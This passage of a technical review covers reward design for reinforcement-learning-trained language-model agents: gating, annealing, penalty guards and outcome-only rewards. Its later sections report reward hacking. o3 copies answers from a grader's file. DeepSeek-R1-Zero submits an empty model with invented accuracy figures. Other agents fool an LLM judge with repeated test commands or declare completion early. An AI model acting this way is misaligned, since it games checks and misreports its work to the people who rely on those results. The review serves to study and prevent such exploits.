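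A success gate removes the incentive to collect a bonus in failed rollouts, but it also prevents the bonus from helping the agent before it succeeds. This matters little in Hu, Shi and colleagues' task, because an agent guessing between two answers is right half the time.

With GRPO, the gated bonus affects the update only when a group contains at least two successes with different rewards. If only one of eight rollouts succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 with or without the bonus. At a success rate of 50%, about 96% of groups of eight have two or more successes. At 4.1%, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld, only about 4% do, assuming all tasks are equally hard.

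The gate also doesn't stop an agent from padding successful rollouts with unnecessary tool calls. If each search earned 0.05 after a success worth 1, an agent that already knew the answer could double its reward by searching 20 times first. Capping the total bonus, or averaging it over the calls instead of summing it, prevents this. The size of the bonus may matter less once the gate is in place. When Hu, Shi and colleagues doubled the weight on tool use, accuracy did not change significantly.

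### Removing the added term during training

Annealing lowers the weight of an added reward during training, usually to zero. The added reward can help the agent discover a behaviour, but later updates favour that behaviour only if it improves the outcome. The Kimi Team anneal both of the orchestrator's added rewards to zero for this reason. In their training curves, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rise together. The finished system ran up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent on broad searches, and its score for the items it found rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

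These results do not show how much the annealing contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the public material lacks the ablation details needed to reproduce the method independently. The video-editing experiment is better evidence, because it compares a decayed weight with a fixed one.

Annealing does not erase what the agent has already learned. After 20 updates with no process reward, the video editor still made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent, and it hit a limit in 6.2% of rollouts, compared with 0.3%. Some of these habits may explain why it did better on Fine Cut. But if a designer waits until an exploit is well established, the remaining updates may not be enough to reverse it. Annealing too early is also a problem, because once the process reward is gone, groups in which every rollout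 fails stop contributing to the update.

The effect of annealing also depends on how the program combines the rewards. Zhao and colleagues normalize the process scores before multiplying them by λ, so lowering λ weakens their effect. If a program instead adds the rewards together before dividing by the group's standard deviation, annealing has no effect in groups with equal outcomes until the weight reaches exactly zero, and neither does shrinking a step cost.

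Ma and colleagues tie the weight to the agent's success instead of a fixed schedule. Part of their reward is a mixture of how well the cited evidence supports the answer and whether the answer is correct:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(τ − c)))

Here c is a running average of correctness, τ is a threshold and κ controls how sharply the weight changes. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, α is 0.95 when the agent is right 20% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 80% of the time. The agent therefore keeps getting help while it usually fails. When Ma and colleagues used an equal mixture throughout, learning was slower at first and levelled off lower, though they show this only as curves. A drawback is that c averages over all tasks, so progress on easy questions also reduces help on hard ones.

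### Rewarding evidence that the agent used

Another defence is to reward something that is harder to do for show. In Proof-of-Use, every passage that a tool returns has an identification number. After each reply, the agent must state whether it was helpful and, if so, cite the passages. The total reward is the average of three parts:

- The citation reward is +1 for a step with valid citations that agree with the agent's verdict, and −1 otherwise. It is averaged over the steps, so extra calls do not increase it.
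- The sensitivity reward checks whether the verdict depends on the text. A program replaces cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of the verdict "helpful" falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7. An agent that would call any text helpful earns nothing. If the agent called the reply unhelpful, the program instead inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability.
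- The answer reward is the mixture of support and correctness.

With the same tools, the resulting agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA and 78.0% on 2Wiki, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for the retrained DeepResearcher. Training on examples written by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning may have helped, but the agent scored only 45.5% and 41.9% after that stage alone.

When a tool's reply contained only the word "content", the Proof-of-Use agent called it unhelpful and tried another tool. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because training had rewarded the agent for noticing replaced text. The sensitivity reward checks only the agent's verdict on a passage, so an agent could learn to judge passages correctly and still answer from memory. The support score lowers the reward for doing this, but its weight shrinks as the agent improves.

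The method has no success gate, so a wrong answer can receive more reward than a correct one. Late in training, when α is close to zero, a wrong answer with perfect citations and a sensitivity reward of 0.7 receives (1 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.57, while a correct answer given without any search receives at most 0.33. This gives the agent a reason to search for things it already knows, which may be acceptable in a research assistant that should show its sources but conflicts with a goal of using fewer tool calls.

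### A penalty-only guard

An agent can also exploit a language model that judges its intermediate work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train agents to repair software and use a command line. The agent first writes a plan, which the system divides into stages, each with completion conditions. Programs check some of these conditions, and a language model judges the others. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix a fault and test the result, the agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

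They use programmed checks to detect such behaviour, including consecutive repetitions and commands that do nothing. A flagged step receives a penalty, but passing the checks earns no bonus, so the agent cannot accumulate reward by passing them repeatedly. The program also scores flagged steps instead of discarding them, so the agent cannot use them to avoid a bad score, as Composer did with broken tool calls.

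The outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A completed stage adds 0.5 in a successful rollout and 0.2 in a failed one, and an incomplete stage subtracts the same amount. A flagged step can then score at most −1:

| Outcome and stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| Success, stage complete | 1.5 | −1 |
| Success, stage incomplete | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure, stage complete | −0.8 | −1 |
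| Failure, stage incomplete | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The stage reward applies only in groups where no rollout succeeds or at least 75% do. In all other groups, successes and failures already provide a useful comparison, so every step receives the outcome as its reward and the agent can gain nothing from the judge.

The guard is strong when most rollouts succeed, since it turns a score of 1.5 into −1, but it is much weaker when they all fail. A flagged step that tricks the judge into marking a stage complete scores −1, which is still better than the −1.2 for an honest step in an incomplete stage. Suppose four failed rollouts each have one step in a stage, with scores of −0.8, −1, −1.2 and −1.2. The mean is −1.05, so the flagged step gets a positive advantage of about 0.3 and the update makes it more likely. A smaller stage reward would not help, because it would give the same advantages. Scoring every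 flagged step in a failed rollout below −1.2 would prevent this.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues state that the guard prevents most of the exploits they commonly saw. Their models improved on their starting models by an average of 9.89% across three benchmarks, but that figure measures the whole method, including the planning stage, so it does not show how much the guard contributed. A programmed guard covers only the tricks its designers have listed. For example, an agent might pass a check for consecutive repetition by adding a comment to a file between two identical tests.

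### Exploring under one reward and updating on another

A designer can also keep the dense reward out of the final policy's update. One policy trains on the dense reward and collects rollouts, and the final policy learns from those rollouts with only the task outcome as its reward. The final policy then gets no reward for habits that raise the dense reward without improving the outcome, but it can still learn from successes the first policy finds.

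Because the rollouts come from a different policy, the update multiplies each rollout's reward by a ratio: the rollout's probability under the second policy divided by its probability under the first, exploring policy. Small differences in action probabilities compound over a long rollout. If the second policy gives each of 50 actions a probability 10% higher, the ratio is about 117, and if each is 10% lower, it is about 0.005. A few rollouts can then dominate the update. Limiting the ratios reduces this noise but introduces bias, and the method still provides no signal if the exploring policy never completes the task.

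## Training when the agent almost never succeeds

A pass-or-fail reward can only reinforce successes that the agent already produces. Training with GRPO therefore leaves an agent unchanged if all its rollouts fail. To train such an agent, a designer needs either a reward that ranks the failures or a way to produce the first successes, such as example rollouts or easier tasks.

### Travel planning with two sizes of model

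In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on only 180 TravelPlanner queries, without SFT. They trained each model five times with each reward. Each run had 500 updates, and each update used 16 queries with 8 rollouts per query. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 other queries.

The rewards use some or all of the five parts described earlier. Two of these measure the share of constraints met, and three are all-or-nothing bonuses. Even the fullest version gives partial credit only for the finished itinerary, so looking up a flight earns nothing in itself, although Zhu, Jiang and colleagues describe this version as process-level feedback.

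The table gives the share of test queries with a full pass, averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Parts that count | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| All five | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
| The three bonuses | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Full pass only | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| From all five to full pass only, in stages | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

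With the full-pass bonus alone, all five runs of the smaller model ended at 0%. The larger model did about as well with that bonus alone as with all five parts of the reward. The 2-point gap is well within the noise.

A few early successes may explain the difference. If the untrained 32-billion-parameter model passed 0.6% of its training rollouts, as it did in testing, each of its first batches of 128 rollouts would have about a 54% chance of containing at least one success. The smaller model passed no test queries before training. With partial credit, model size mattered little. In longer runs with all five parts, the smaller model peaked at 56.4% and the larger model at 56.9%.

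### The required format as an obstacle

A plan earns no reward unless it is valid JSON with the required fields for every day. In testing, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model delivered a valid plan for 41.9% of queries, while the untrained 8-billion-parameter model delivered none. The smaller model still delivered none after training that rewarded only full passes.

When only a full pass counts, a valid plan that breaks one constraint gets a reward of 0, the same as unreadable text. Counting all five parts gives almost any valid plan some reward, so the agent can learn the format first. Agents trained this way delivered valid plans 99.5% of the time.

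The format cannot have been the only obstacle. Some of the smaller model's training rollouts must have been valid, or the five-part reward would have been zero as well. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues could have measured how much the format mattered by adding a small reward for valid JSON or doing brief SFT on the format, but they tried neither. They describe the failed runs as collapses, but the model may never have begun to learn, since their update had no term besides the reward that would have changed it much.

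The runs with three bonuses failed differently. Their average success rate and its wide interval are consistent with three runs at 0% and two at about 33%. Across all five runs, the agents delivered valid plans 99.9% of the time and met every explicit constraint on 48.6% of queries, slightly more than with all five parts of the reward. The failed runs had apparently learned the format and the user's explicit requirements, but never met all eight commonsense constraints at once. Meeting seven of the eight earned nothing, so the reward did not encourage the agent to improve from five to seven.

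### Warming up on partial credit

An agent may need partial credit only until it starts to succeed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming puzzles in which the model writes, in a single response, a program in an invented language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given colour sequence. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts.

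Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each. The three training methods gave very different results:

| Reward | Share of programs that pass every test |
|---|---|
| Full pass only | Stays at zero |
| Share of tests passed | Under 0.01% when the reward levels off, after about 100 updates |
| Share of tests passed, then full pass only | Under 1% for about 450 updates after the switch, then a jump to nearly 100% |

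The model trained in two phases solved every held-out puzzle in this family. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same long plateau and sudden jump.

The switch may have helped because of how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, eight pass half the tests, seven pass 80% and one passes them all. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the correct program gets an advantage of 2.00 and the seven that pass 80% get 0.81 each, or 5.7 in total. Most of the positive advantage therefore goes to programs that don't work. If only a full pass is rewarded, the correct program gets 3.87 and every other program gets −0.26.

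The warm-up also helped on a puzzle family that the model solved occasionally. After 100 updates with the share of tests passed as the reward, the model improved faster and more steadily when rewarded only for passing every test than it did with that reward from the start. Without the warm-up, its performance sometimes fell. This comparison rests on one training curve for each method, so it is only suggestive.

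On a harder family, the warm-up failed. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, while the rate of full passes stayed at zero. A program can pass many tests without being close to a solution. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is the correct result.

In the travel experiments, by contrast, the smaller model did worse when Zhu, Jiang and colleagues removed the partial credit in stages. They began removing it after 100 updates, but longer runs show that the model could still improve with it at that point. The middle stage lasted 300 updates and also used the three bonuses that had failed on their own in three of five runs. The puzzle-solving model, however, had stopped improving before the switch. These results suggest that a designer should drop partial credit when it stops helping rather than after a fixed number of updates.

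### Estimates of success that are zero everywhere

Some methods reward progress without any list of subgoals or tests. They estimate the chance of success before and after each step, and credit the step with the difference:

step advantage = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

V is the share of attempts that succeed when a model continues from a given point. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested two such methods on a graph-search task. The graph has a centre with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model reads a list of connections and must write the path from the centre to a given end node. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never found the path.

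VinePPO estimates V from three continuations by the model in training. If no continuation ever succeeds, the estimate is 0 before and after each step, so every step advantage is also 0. Progress Rewards takes its continuations from a second model, the prover. When the prover was the untrained model with four tries at each continuation, it failed too, and the estimates were again 0. Both methods ended with no successes, as did ordinary training on the final answer.

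Both methods did learn the task on a smaller graph, with three branches of three nodes, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer updates than ordinary training to do so.

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two stronger provers. One, trained on graphs with five branches of five nodes, solved 65% of the hard graphs. The other, trained on a mixture of those graphs and the hard ones, solved 85%. These provers gave non-zero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, but the model still solved nothing and often ended up repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model. A prover may be able to finish from a point where the model can't.

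The provers may also have been too strong. A prover that succeeds on 65% of single tries will succeed at least once in four independent tries 98.5% of the time. A useful step can hardly raise an estimate that high, because the prover would probably have succeeded without it.

These failures are little evidence about rewards for progress measured by an outside program. For this task, a program could count how many nodes of the path are right before the first mistake. Even an agent choosing branches at random would be right one time in ten, so about 41% of groups of five rollouts would contain at least one correct first move. The reward would then rank some failures above others, although none reached the end. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test such a reward. The constraints used by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues and the program tests used by Sun and colleagues are checks of this kind, and they can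 score two failures differently even if no rollout has ever succeeded.

An estimate learned from outcomes cannot do this. In Wang, Leong and colleagues' method, for example, a model that assigns a contribution of 0 to every step fits the data perfectly if every outcome is 0. The problem did not arise in their work because their fine-tuned agent already solved most of its test tasks before they trained the estimator.

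### First successes from SFT

SFT can give an agent its first successes without changing the reward. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison with *Planner-R1* in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, which also uses TravelPlanner for training. They had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempt 5,000 queries and kept 1,198 successful rollouts. They used these rollouts for SFT, then trained each agent with GRPO on 1,000 new queries.

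| Model | Untrained | After SFT | SFT, then full pass only | SFT, then all five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| 3B | 0.0% | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 7B | 0.1% | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% |

If all queries were equally hard, a success rate of 6.9% would mean that about 44% of groups of eight contain at least one success. Even the smallest model could therefore learn from full passes alone, unlike the 8-billion-parameter model in *Planner-R1*.

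After SFT, partial credit made little difference to success on this benchmark. The gap between the two rewards in the table is at most 1.9 points, about the standard error from the choice of test queries. Wu and colleagues conclude that reward for success alone (full pass) is insufficient because some other reward always did slightly better, but their results don't support such a strong claim. The best of their four rewards beat full pass by only 1.1 to 3.3 points, and they report a single result per setting.

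The two travel studies differ in more than SFT. Wu and colleagues used more training queries and different base models, and had a separate model convert each itinerary into JSON before scoring. This conversion removed the format problem that may have held back the agents in *Planner-R1*.

Two other 2026 studies show that a more generous reward does not always replace a better starting point:

- In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a model earned separate credit for marking off its reasoning, for reasoning in Japanese and for a correct answer. Without SFT, an average of 58% of batches had no variation in reward, and the share peaked at 78%. With SFT first, it stayed below 7%.
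- In *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026), a 600-million-parameter model answered questions without a prompt to guide it. It started at exactly zero accuracy even with a reshaped reward. GRPO did learn when the model had a prompt, which is a cheaper remedy than SFT and worth trying first.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Starting with SFT is sensible when good examples exist. But the DeepSeek model produced usable rollouts for only about 24% of queries, and on harder tasks no available model may succeed at all.

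Solutions written by people can be poor substitutes for a model's own successful attempts. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on human solutions to mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. When training continued long enough for the model to fit the solutions closely, it memorized them and its answers lost the variety that reinforcement learning needs. When training stopped earlier, the model didn't write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions.

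### Easier tasks

Easier tasks need no examples and no measure of progress, but they must teach something that the hard task requires. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this by replacing half of their hard graphs with easier ones and rewarding only correct answers:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Does the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes |
| Two branches of five nodes | No |
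| Five branches of two nodes | No |
| All three kinds, in equal shares with the hard graphs | Yes |

In both failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. When the easy tasks had two branches, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. When their branches were two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly, without backtracking. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every difficulty available, since a designer can rarely tell in advance which tasks will teach the right behaviour.

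Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with their puzzles. After training on basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised matching colour patterns and another practised treating the colours as binary digits, which was about equally hard. The first copy went on to solve nearly all the puzzles about colour sequences, while the second levelled off at a low success rate. Related practice can therefore replace the warm-up on partial credit, but the warm-up needed only existing tests.

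Mixing in easier problems can also do harm. Qu and colleagues combined 256 of their unsolved mathematics problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. At first the model solved more of the hard problems than when it trained on them alone, but it then levelled off at a lower rate. Mixing in problems that it solved about 60% of the time was worse still. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which updates that keep improving tasks that already earn reward slow progress on the others, because all the tasks share the same parameters.

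A smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one helps reconcile these results. Adding a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning of the hard one, while adding an unrelated problem slowed it a lot. The graphs all require the same kind of search, whereas a collection of mathematics problems may have little in common.

Wu and colleagues' travel queries also share the same tools and commonsense constraints. Starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), agents trained only on hard queries reached 25.9% success, those trained only on easy queries reached 45.3%, and those trained on a mixture reached 49.9%. The reward in these runs started with partial credit, so easier tasks can still help an agent that has both SFT and partial credit.

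### Hints and differences between failures

Qu and colleagues' own method uses human solutions as hints rather than text to imitate. It gives the model the opening of a solution and asks it to continue. They choose the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeds at least once, then train on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. When tested without hints, the model solved about 10% more of the hard problems within 16 attempts than it did with standard training.

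The skills the model learned with hints carried over to attempts without them, partly because it often went back over the early steps. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat anything from the hint, it did better with hints and worse without them. The equivalent for an agent would be to start some rollouts partway through a known success. This requires an environment that can restore a state from the middle of a run, but it doesn't require a measure of progress.

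Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* that shortly before a model first solved a mathematics problem, it tended to be more uncertain near the start of its failed attempts. For each attempt, they measure the model's uncertainty over the first 20% of the response relative to the whole response. When every attempt in a group fails, they penalize the attempts with the highest ratios most strongly, because the model had more plausible alternatives near the start of those attempts and is easier to redirect there. Their method needs neither a solution nor an outside check.

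With this method, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, or about three and two more problems out of 30, respectively. The ratio also measures only the model's uncertainty, so an agent that is unsure about its first search is not necessarily closer to buying the right sneakers.

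## When reward at the end alone has been enough

An agent that already succeeds sometimes can learn from a pass-or-fail reward alone, and several agents have improved a lot this way. Fewer experiments show whether a shaped reward would have improved them more.

### A customer-service agent with a plain reward

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the shop and airline tasks of tau-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The agent earns 1 if it completes the task within the company's policy and 0 otherwise. They chose this reward partly because many different conversations and sequences of tool calls can lead to the right outcome, and it treats them all alike, and partly because it gives the agent nothing for well-formed calls that don't solve the task. They also suspect that elaborate rewards discourage trial and error.

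They even removed part of Tau-bench's check during training. The benchmark normally fails an agent that leaves out certain facts, such as how many items of clothing are in stock, but this requirement made it harder for the models to learn correct tool use.

Three Qwen3 models first learned from about 2,000 example rollouts. They were then trained with GRPO on 165 tasks, with eight rollouts per task and at most 30 steps per rollout.

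| Model and tasks | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, tau-bench airline | 11.0% | 12.0% | 29.5% |
| 14B, tau-bench airline | 13.0% | 23.0% | 42.0% |
| 32B, tau-bench airline | 18.5% | 36.0% | 46.5% |
| 8B, tau2-bench telecom | 19.1% | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| 14B, tau2-bench telecom | 29.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% |
| 32B, tau2-bench telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

The airline scores probably overstate what the agents learned. The training set had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as the benchmark's test sets, so the agents were probably tested on tasks they had practised. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because the GRPO stage included none of them. SFT lowered telecom success at every model size. GRPO more than reversed the drop, but the final models beat the untrained ones by only 2.7 to 3.5 points.

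All three models succeeded often enough at the start for GRPO to work. At a 12% success rate, only about 36% of groups of eight would be all failures if every task were equally hard. The largest model improved even without SFT on the airline tasks of tau2-bench, going from 23.5% to 41.0% with GRPO alone and to 45.4% with SFT and GRPO together. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, however, GRPO alone left it at its starting score of about 19%, while SFT and GRPO together raised it to 28.4%.

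Zhao, Wang and colleagues did not report training an agent with added rewards for format or tool use, so their suspicion about elaborate rewards remains untested.

### Terminal-only agents side by side

The table adds agents from four other papers. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) uses a simulated app in which the agent must click through a tree of screens to reach a target screen. The other two papers are the travel-planning studies, *Planner-R1* and the one by Wu and colleagues.

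| Agent | Model size | Task | Success before reinforcement learning | After terminal-only training | With a richer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 32B | tau2-bench airline, up to 30 steps | 31.1%, after SFT | 45.4% | No comparison |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues, no SFT | 32B | The same | 23.5%, untrained | 41.0% | No comparison |
| Xu and colleagues, GRPO | 7B | ScienceWorld, 30 steps or more | 7.8%, untrained | 81.6% | Only figures from another paper |
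| *GUI Exploration Lab* | 7B | Simulated app, targets 1 to 7 clicks away | 14.3%, after SFT | 17.5% | 17.2%, but with a different kind of training |
| *Planner-R1* | 32B | Travel planning | 0.6%, untrained | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 7B | Travel planning | 19.7%, after SFT | 60.9% | 62.8% |

Only the two travel-planning studies and Normann and colleagues' test of a bonus for finishing early changed the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. The travel-planning studies compared pass-or-fail rewards with partial credit, so they don't test rewards for individual steps. In Normann and colleagues' test, the reward without the bonus did better by the end of training.

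The comparison in *GUI Exploration Lab* is less clear. One agent earned 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise. The other earned separate rewards at every step for the correct action type, click location, icon name and format. With one attempt per task, the two were almost equal. With five, the terminal-only agent reached 25.2% of targets and the step-rewarded agent 22.3%. But the terminal-only agent practised in the live app, while the step-rewarded agent learned single steps from recorded paths, so the practice may explain the difference. The terminal-only agent's training may also have started from the step-rewarded agent, because its first recorded test score during training, 63.5, was already close to the step-rewarded agent's final score of 63.7.

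The results fit the idea that live practice helps most on long routes, where an agent has to recover from wrong clicks. For targets seven clicks away, the terminal-only agent succeeded on 2.9% of first attempts (about 11 of 384 tasks) and the step-rewarded agent on 0.8% (about 3). For targets two clicks away, the step-rewarded agent did better, with 59.7% against 52.9%.

A terminal reward can also fail because of the training algorithm. On ScienceWorld, Xu and colleagues got an average success rate of 81.6% with GRPO but only 38.4% with PPO, using the same reward. During PPO training, the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens, swung up and down while the reward it earned stagnated. They added one term to the update that encourages entropy and another that penalizes entropy for moving too far from its past average. PPO then averaged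 96.8%. On ALFWorld the same terms raised PPO only from 72.3% to 73.4%, so they don't help this much on every task. Still, when a PPO agent fails on a terminal reward, GRPO or steadier entropy is worth trying before concluding that the reward is too sparse.

Xu and colleagues also list a ScienceWorld score of 67.2% for a method that rewards reasoning steps. They copied this figure, and the untrained model's 7.8%, from another paper with its own set-up, so neither is a fair comparison.

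### How much a final reward can reveal

A reward at every step seems to carry far more information than one number at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the difference can be modest. In their setting, each step has a true reward that depends only on the state and the action, and the rewards in a rollout add up to its outcome R. The learner has n recorded rollouts and sees only R for each. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose sums best match the outcomes, by minimizing the total over all rollouts of:

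(r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

Here H is the number of steps. The learner then trains on the estimated step rewards as if they were the true ones. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, the error in the estimated return of any policy is at most about:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidates) / n)

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded rollouts do.

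Suppose the recorded agent chose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, and the state is just the step number. A policy that always chooses correctly takes each right action twice as often as the recorded agent, so C is 2. But it produces the sequence of ten right actions 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often. The theorem shows that learning from outcomes need only depend on the smaller number, although researchers had expected it to depend on the larger one.

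The proof shows that, for states the recorded rollouts visit often, errors in the estimated rewards cannot cancel, with early steps rated too high and later ones too low. Once a rollout reaches such a state, what happens next does not depend on how it got there. If the early errors varied between rollouts, they would be combined with many different later errors, and some of the totals would be visibly wrong.

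Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data learning from outcomes alone requires. With coverage held fixed, getting within ε of the best return on a task of H steps takes on the order of H⁴/ε² rollouts when the learner sees only outcomes, and H³/ε² when it sees every step's reward. For a 30-step task, that is about 30 times as many rollouts, ignoring constant factors.

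Jia and colleagues also show how to derive step rewards from outcomes when a designer can restart the environment from any state. The reward for an action is the average return after taking it minus the average return from the state before it, with a fixed policy completing the rollouts in both cases. This leaves the best policy unchanged because, on average, the new reward equals the original one plus potential-based shaping, with the fixed policy's expected return as the potential. Using only the average return after the action can produce a worse policy. It has the same fault as rewarding an agent at every step for its level of progress instead of the change in its progress.

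### Where agents break the assumptions

The theorem is much weaker if the state contains the whole history, as it does for most language-model agents. In the ten-step example, the last state would include all nine earlier choices, and C would rise from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models whose state is the text so far.

Coverage then depends directly on the success rate. If the recorded agent succeeds with probability p, C must be at least 1/p for a policy that always succeeds, because that policy puts all of its probability on rollouts that the recorded agent produces with a total probability of only p. This minimum is about 3 for the customer-service agent that started at 31.1% and about 167 for the travel-planning agent that started at 0.6%.

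The outcome must also be a sum of step rewards. In many agent tasks, the outcome is closer to a product, because one failed step makes the whole attempt fail. Ren and Xie prove that the number of rollouts needed for such tasks can grow like 2^H, even when C is at most 2. In their hard case, the learner must discover a hidden sequence of H choices, each between two options. A random rollout gets them all right with probability 1/2^H, and a failure rules out only one sequence. To get the expected shortfall in success below 1/8, the learner needs more than 2^(H−2) rollouts, which is 262,144 for 20 steps. The designer could turn the outcome into a sum by recording in the state whether every choice so far was right, but coverage would then get exponentially worse as H grows.

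Both results concern a fixed set of recorded rollouts, but most agents in this field collect new rollouts as they train. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that learning from outcomes can also be efficient in this setting, provided that a single distribution of states and actions covers everything the candidate policies might do. They also construct a two-step task that can be learned efficiently from step rewards, but where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward.

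Their efficient algorithm estimates the step rewards and the value of each action together, then deliberately tries actions that might turn out well. GRPO instead samples from the current policy and gives every step in a rollout the same advantage. The theory therefore describes what an algorithm could learn from outcomes but does not explain why GRPO worked for the agents in the table.

### Exploiting the final check

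An agent rewarded only at the end has no intermediate rewards to exploit, but it can still exploit the final check. In one run of *GUI Exploration Lab*, the agent could click or declare the task complete, and it began to declare completion too early. Its outputs became much shorter and its reward rose quickly, but it did not learn to find the target. A check that only tested whether the agent was on the target screen would have given no reward for stopping elsewhere, so the check in this run must have given some credit for the declaration itself.

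The remedy was to train almost entirely on clicks. Output length then stayed stable and the reward rose more slowly, as the agent learned to navigate. This works in a simulator that detects when the agent has arrived, but in a real app the agent has to decide for itself when it has finished.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often finished models take such shortcuts. It gives 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step tasks such as searching logs, building a prediction model and speeding up a program. Each task can be solved honestly, but the files the agent can read also make shortcuts possible. In one task, finding certain records in a 50-megabyte log takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 took two, by copying the answers from a file meant for the grader. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions, which never opens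 the trained model, and then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but learned mainly from examples. The two models differ in all of their later training, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

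*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, raised the rate of exploits. The increase ranged from 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models and was largest on programming tasks. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase reflects greater ability. Neither study includes a model trained with shaped rewards, so they don't show whether terminal-only training leads to more exploits than shaping does.

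Exploits also became more common when tasks were harder to solve honestly. Thaman made the tasks more difficult but left the shortcuts unchanged, which raised the median length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. The share of attempts that used an exploit rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Thaman protected the check by removing the grader's files from the agent's reach, making the checks stricter and verifying intermediate steps. These changes cut the exploit rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. A designer who relies on a single final check can take most of these precautions without adding any reward terms.

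### Behaviour that the final check ignores

The o3 run that copied the grader's answers would also get the full pass-or-fail reward, because the records it submitted were correct. Nor does such a reward penalize harmless-looking waste or real risks. Suppose a customer-service agent changes the delivery address on the wrong order, notices the mistake and changes it back. The database ends in the correct state, so the agent gets the same reward as one that made no mistake. Zhao, Wang and colleagues removed the requirement to tell the customer certain facts, so their training reward also didn't depend on whether the customer got them.

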